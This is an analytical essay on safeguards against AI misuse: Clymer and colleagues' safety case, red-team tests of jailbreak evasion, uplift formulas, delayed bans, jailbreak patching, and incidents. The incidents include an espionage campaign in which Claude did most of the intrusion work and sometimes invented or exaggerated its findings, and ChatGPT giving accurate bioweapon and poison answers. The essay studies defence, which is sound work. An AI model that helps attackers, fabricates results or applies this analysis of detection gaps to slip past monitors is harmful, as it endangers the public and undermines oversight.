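Clymer and colleagues' safety case treats a ban as a delay. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Theirs concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, where a novice is one person with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked on the paper and explains the paper's purpose in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. Developers already test their safeguards, but they lack a way to decide from the results whether a model is safe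 enough to release.

### Putting a price on a ban

The developer's experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. A red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. For each team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading the safeguards.

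During this test, the developer tells team members when it would have banned them and adds the hours they would have lost to their total, without actually banning them. Repeated real bans would leave them less time to look for weaknesses and make the results more erratic. Team members earn more for a better result, so they still have a reason to avoid bans.

A second red team estimates how many hours each ban adds by timing how long it takes to regain access despite the provider's identity checks. Experts then adjust this figure because a real attacker might also use illegal means that the team can't try. The developer needs to run this test only once for a given set of identity checks.

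A campaign leads to k × d/u bans on average, so if each one costs c hours, the total delay averages

c × k × d/u

In the earlier example of 20 useful answers and two bans on average, an attacker who lost 20 hours to each ban (an invented figure) would lose 40 hours, or one working week. That would matter to someone willing to spend a month on the project, but hardly to someone willing to spend a year.

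Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, gives some evidence of how long it takes to evade safeguards. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. These four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average, or about six hours per answer. After getting seven answers, they spent at least three more hours on the last one.

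Anthropic ran the challenge on earlier classifiers than the ones it later deployed. It warned that the deployed versions were smaller and designed to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to evade. Neither Anthropic's report nor the safety case gives a measured figure for the hours lost to a ban.

### From hours to yearly risk

Clymer and colleagues convert these hours into yearly risk with what they call an uplift model. Uplift is the extra harm that occurs because the assistant exists. The model needs four quantities:

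- a, the number of campaigns per year;
- H, the average damage from a successful campaign (the paper writes this as D);
- f(t), the distribution of how long attackers persist before giving up;
- p(t), the chance that a campaign succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it.

The yearly risk is then

R = a × H × ∫₀^∞ p(t) f(t) dt

For each length of time, the developer multiplies the chance of success by the share of attackers who persist that long, then adds up the results. This gives the average chance of success, which the developer multiplies by the number of campaigns and the damage each success does.

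The success curve p(t) has three versions. Experts estimate p_none, for attackers with no assistant, and p_pre, for attackers who have the assistant without its safeguards. The developer gets p_post, for attackers who face the safeguards, by shifting p_pre to the right:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here Q is the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per unit of time with the unguarded assistant, so r requests take r/Q. E(r) is the extra time that evading the safeguards and replacing banned accounts takes over those r requests. An attacker who faces the safeguards therefore reaches the same chance of success as one who doesn't, but later by E(r). The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

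U = R_post − R_none

The published paper seems to contain a misprint here. Its equation for R_none, the second of the four, uses the curve p_pre where it should use p_none, which the paper defines as the chance of success when no assistant is available. As printed, the equation would make the model compare the safeguarded assistant with the same assistant without safeguards. Safeguards can only delay the attacker in this model, so the uplift could never be greater than zero, and every assistant would pass.

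### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose ten people start campaigns each year and work on them 40 hours a week. Five give up after four weeks, three after 12 and two after 32. With an unguarded assistant, the chance of success after t weeks is (t/40)², which gives 1%, 9% and 64% for the three groups. Without an assistant, the same progress takes four times as long.

An attacker with the unguarded assistant makes ten requests a week, or one every four working hours. Evading the safeguards adds two hours per request. The provider also bans the attacker once for every ten requests fulfilled, and each ban sets them back 20 hours, or another two hours per request on average. A request now takes eight hours instead of four. Someone who persists for 32 weeks gets only as far as they would have got in 16 weeks without the safeguards, so their chance of success falls from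 64% to 16%.

| Situation | Hours per request | Expected successes per year | Successes added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 0.10 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 4 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Safeguards but no bans | 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Safeguards, and each ban costs 20 hours | 8 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Safeguards, and each ban costs 60 hours | 12 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

If each success did $1 billion of damage, the uplift with 20-hour bans would be $300 million a year. The developer would compare this with the limit it had set in advance.

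In this example, increasing the time lost to each ban greatly reduces the attacker's uplift. If each ban took 100 hours, a request would take 16 hours, and the attacker would do no better than without the assistant. Above 100 hours, the formula gives a negative uplift, but a real attacker would stop using the assistant.

The result also depends heavily on the most persistent attackers. The two people who keep going for 32 weeks account for 80% of the expected successes in every row. If one more person persisted for 32 weeks instead of 12, every figure in the third column would rise by about a third. Developers can test how long their safeguards take to evade, but they have to rely on expert judgement to estimate how long a would-be terrorist persists.

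### Assumptions and limits of the safety case

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose its numbers so that the errors overstate the risk. For example, they assume that attackers are independent. A universal jailbreak that spreads online would violate this assumption, because one person's discovery would shorten other attackers' campaigns.

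The model also assumes that the assistant affects an attacker's chances only through time, so it leaves out fear of the police. A novice might abandon the plan after a first ban, even if opening another account would take only an hour. In that case, the model overstates the risk.

Another assumption is that attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing from more. This is plausible for a novice who spends most of the day in a laboratory, but much less so for someone who uses AI agents to attack computer networks, where faster answers mean faster progress.

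The test deliberately favours the attacker in some ways. Red-team members are better at evading safeguards than most novices, and they may start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers, often in a particular order. Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution of this kind could "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. They also call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

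The argument's most serious limit is that it is hard to make for harms that need few requests, because a one-time delay does little to stop people who are prepared to work for months. Suppose, in the worked example, that one answer supplied all the useful help and took 50 hours to get, and that the attacker then continued at the unguarded speed. The expected number of successes would fall only from 1.60 to 1.42 a year.

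Anthropic acknowledges the same limit in its own argument. It expects people without expertise to need dozens of queries over weeks or months to build a weapon, and says its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough. Someone might get a good plan from the model quickly and then carry it out without further help. Anthropic considers this less likely but says it can't be confident.

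### When the ban comes late

The survival formulas in earlier sections assume that the provider acts as soon as it detects a request. In practice, a flag may wait for a reviewer while the attacker carries on. Suppose that the attacker still gets L answers before the ban takes effect, counting the answer to the detected request. A campaign that needs n answers then succeeds if the provider detects none of the first n − L requests:

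survival = (1 − d)^(n − L)

Here d is the chance that an attempt triggers a detection that eventually leads to a ban. If L is at least n, the campaign always succeeds. The table uses Greenblatt's example of 100 requests and a 5% detection rate.

| Answers obtained after detection (L) | Survival at d = 5% | Detection rate that would bring survival back to 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.5% |
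| 50 | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| 80 | 36% | 23% |
| 95 | 77% | 64% |
| 100 | 100% | None |

A delay before the provider acts can make a long campaign as likely to succeed as a short one. If the delay is 80 requests, an attacker who needs 100 answers has the same chance of success as one who needs 20 when the provider acts at once. If each request has a 5% chance of being detected, adding about 14 requests of delay doubles the attacker's chance of success.

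More attackers can succeed when ban delays vary, even if the average delay stays the same. If every ban comes 40 requests late, 4.6% of attackers succeed. If the provider bans half of attackers immediately and the other half 80 requests late, the average delay is still 40 requests, but 18% succeed. A provider that reviews most cases within minutes but leaves a few for weeks may therefore be less safe than its average delay suggests.

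For harms that grow with volume, a delayed ban adds to the useful answers each account provides. At a detection rate of 5%, an account provides 19 useful answers on average if the ban is immediate and 19 + L if it comes L requests later. With a delay of 1,000 requests, Greenblatt's limit of 100,000 cybercrime answers would allow about 98 attacker accounts instead of 5,300.

### Review time and the speed of agents

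When a provider is slow to act, the attacker gets extra answers, equal in number to the attacker's request rate multiplied by the delay. The laboratory novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues sent about 23 prompts a day. At that rate, a one-day delay gives the attacker about 23 extra answers, and an attacker who needs 100 answers has a 1.9% chance of getting them all. With a three-day delay, the chance is 20%. With a five-day delay, the attacker always gets all 100 before the provider acts.

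Safeguards that slow the attacker also reduce the damage from slow review. If they halved the rate to 11 or 12 prompts a day, the attacker would get about 35 answers during a three-day review delay instead of 69, and the chance of success would fall from 20% to 3.6%. OpenAI can delay an answer while it runs more checks, which can slow the attacker even if the checks find nothing.

AI agents can send requests far faster than people. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that made thousands of requests at its peak, several per second. At two requests a second, an agent sends 7,200 in an hour. To limit the attacker to ten answers after detection, the provider would have to act within five seconds, which is too fast for any human reviewer.

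Such an attack succeeds more slowly than its requests per second suggest, because many of an agent's requests achieve little on their own. In one example from the espionage campaign, Claude worked for two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database, while the human operator needed five to 20 minutes to check the results and approve what to take. A provider may therefore have hours, but probably not days, to stop an intrusion.

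Criminals have worked at a similar speed since then. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a breach of a software company that took only hours from first access to bulk data theft. In another case, the attacker went from one stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

When attacks are this fast, a provider needs to respond automatically before human review. It could pause an account after several flags, as Greenblatt suggested, and let reviewers decide later whether to ban the user or lift the pause. Like a block, a pause can be justified by weaker evidence than a ban, but the four-flag rule in the earlier example would still pause the accounts of about 19,000 innocent users.

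### Patching the weakness

A provider can also block the technique an attacker relies on, which affects everyone who uses it, including people whose accounts no monitor has flagged. In the safety case, the developer collects jailbreaks from its own classifiers, the internet and people it pays to report them, then retrains its models every 24 hours.

Daily patching works well against attackers who can use only a few answers a day. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can't benefit from more than three, because the rest of the work takes up their time. If the developer finds and patches every jailbreak within a day, each one yields three answers, and an attacker who needs 100 has to find 34 jailbreaks. Finding them would take 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work, at 50 hours each, the average in Anthropic's challenge. But an attacker who can use 100 answers in one day needs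 only one jailbreak.

The same difference complicates testing. A red-team member who finds a jailbreak could use it on the whole list of requests in an afternoon, before the daily patch. The developer therefore retrains the safeguards during the test after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If the team finds too few jailbreaks to measure how well patching works, the developer can make several variations of one jailbreak, give them to different team members and treat each as a separate trial.

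Anthropic measured how much a patch can achieve. It split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date, had language models write variations on the older attacks, and trained a classifier on those variations. On the newer half, attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. If these rates were u in the race formula, with d at 1%, an attacker's chance of getting 20 useful answers would fall from 18% to practically zero.

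That calculation is probably too favourable to the defender. The newer prompts came from the same red-teaming exercise as the older ones, so many of the attacks may have been similar. An attacker with a new kind of jailbreak could still succeed on most requests, and Anthropic expects some future attacks to bypass these defences entirely. The patch also increased false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought training on more examples of harmless biology could reduce this.

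Anthropic could build the new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, but putting it into service could take days. It expects to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers. More fundamental weaknesses may need new defences that take weeks or months to develop. Just building and evaluating a classifier takes about as long as the fastest intrusions in Anthropic's 2026 report, so a new classifier protects mainly against later attacks.

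The provider also has to learn about a jailbreak before patching it. Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, which it calculates as $520 an hour for a skilled person who needs 50 hours to find one. It also hires outside companies to watch public forums and black markets. Anthropic is more likely to learn of a jailbreak that many people share than one that a single attacker keeps secret.

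Anthropic forecast that, with these measures, an effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in five to ten, but it gave no measured rate. At that rate, someone who needs 100 answers and can use three a day would need 34 days of access, spread over roughly six to eleven months. Someone who can use all 100 answers in a day would only have to wait for the next jailbreak to appear.

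### Three months to the risk limit

Patching may also fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless and leaves the developer unable to repair them. In the simulation, novices start campaigns at random times. When the jailbreak appears, those already at work keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone using an unguarded assistant. The simulation tracks how the yearly rate of harm changes.

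With the example settings, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit. The developer in the safety case has committed to respond within one month, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant. It would therefore act with two months to spare.

The three months come from the chosen settings, and the one-month deadline is arbitrary, as Clymer and colleagues say. The delay exists because campaigns in the simulation are slow, so most of the extra successes from a jailbreak released today come months later. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a month would be far too long. The paper leaves such fast harms as an open problem.

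The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people start campaigns. This seems optimistic, since news of a working jailbreak could attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. If the number of new campaigns doubled, the risk would reach the limit sooner, and the developer would have less than two months to spare.

### Espionage before the ban

The espionage campaign shows how much a fast attacker can do before a provider removes access. Anthropic detected the Chinese state-sponsored group behind it in mid-September 2025. The group's targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

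Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the organisations affected. Its report does not specify whether each of the handful of successful intrusions happened before detection or during the investigation, or how many requests the group made in each period, so L can't be calculated. The accounts that Anthropic banned stayed open for at most ten days after the first detection, and most may have closed much sooner.

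The group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, as expected when the risk compounds across attempts, but only after the group had launched its attacks. The group took login details, system configurations and sensitive operational data. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its access to the victims' networks on to other teams. Banning the group's Claude accounts could not remove that access, because those teams no longer needed Claude to get in.

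The bans may still have protected many of the other targets. The group was working on several organisations at once, and the operators had to check Claude's work because it sometimes invented results or exaggerated its findings. Each day without a ban would have given them more time to check. After the campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

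### Accounts banned after the answers

The users who asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons from summer 2025 onwards may have needed far fewer answers. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarised what current and former employees of AI companies and outside specialists had told the Wall Street Journal. Most of the questions were about poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users only after they had received the answers.

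These reports don't include how many questions each user asked or how long OpenAI took to act. The bans may have worked as intended if they came early in what would have become long campaigns. For someone who wanted a single recipe, n is 1, so a ban after the first answer comes too late to keep them from getting it.

The model's willingness to answer was part of the problem. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with little education create biological hazards, and employees kept finding problematic answers after its release. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that would block health researchers. Such leniency is much riskier when one answer may be enough than when misuse requires a long campaign.

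Pearl argued that reliable books were probably still more dangerous than AI models. A user who has received accurate instructions may still have to get materials and learn practical skills, which leaves time for the police to intervene if they know about the case. OpenAI referred none of these users to law enforcement. It told the Journal that it refers such questions when it considers them credible, real-world dangers.

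The AI Incident Reporting Act, a US bill introduced in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the authorities within seven days, according to CybersecAsia. If a report identified the user, seven days could be soon enough to stop someone who still had months of laboratory work to do, but might be too late to prevent a simple poisoning.
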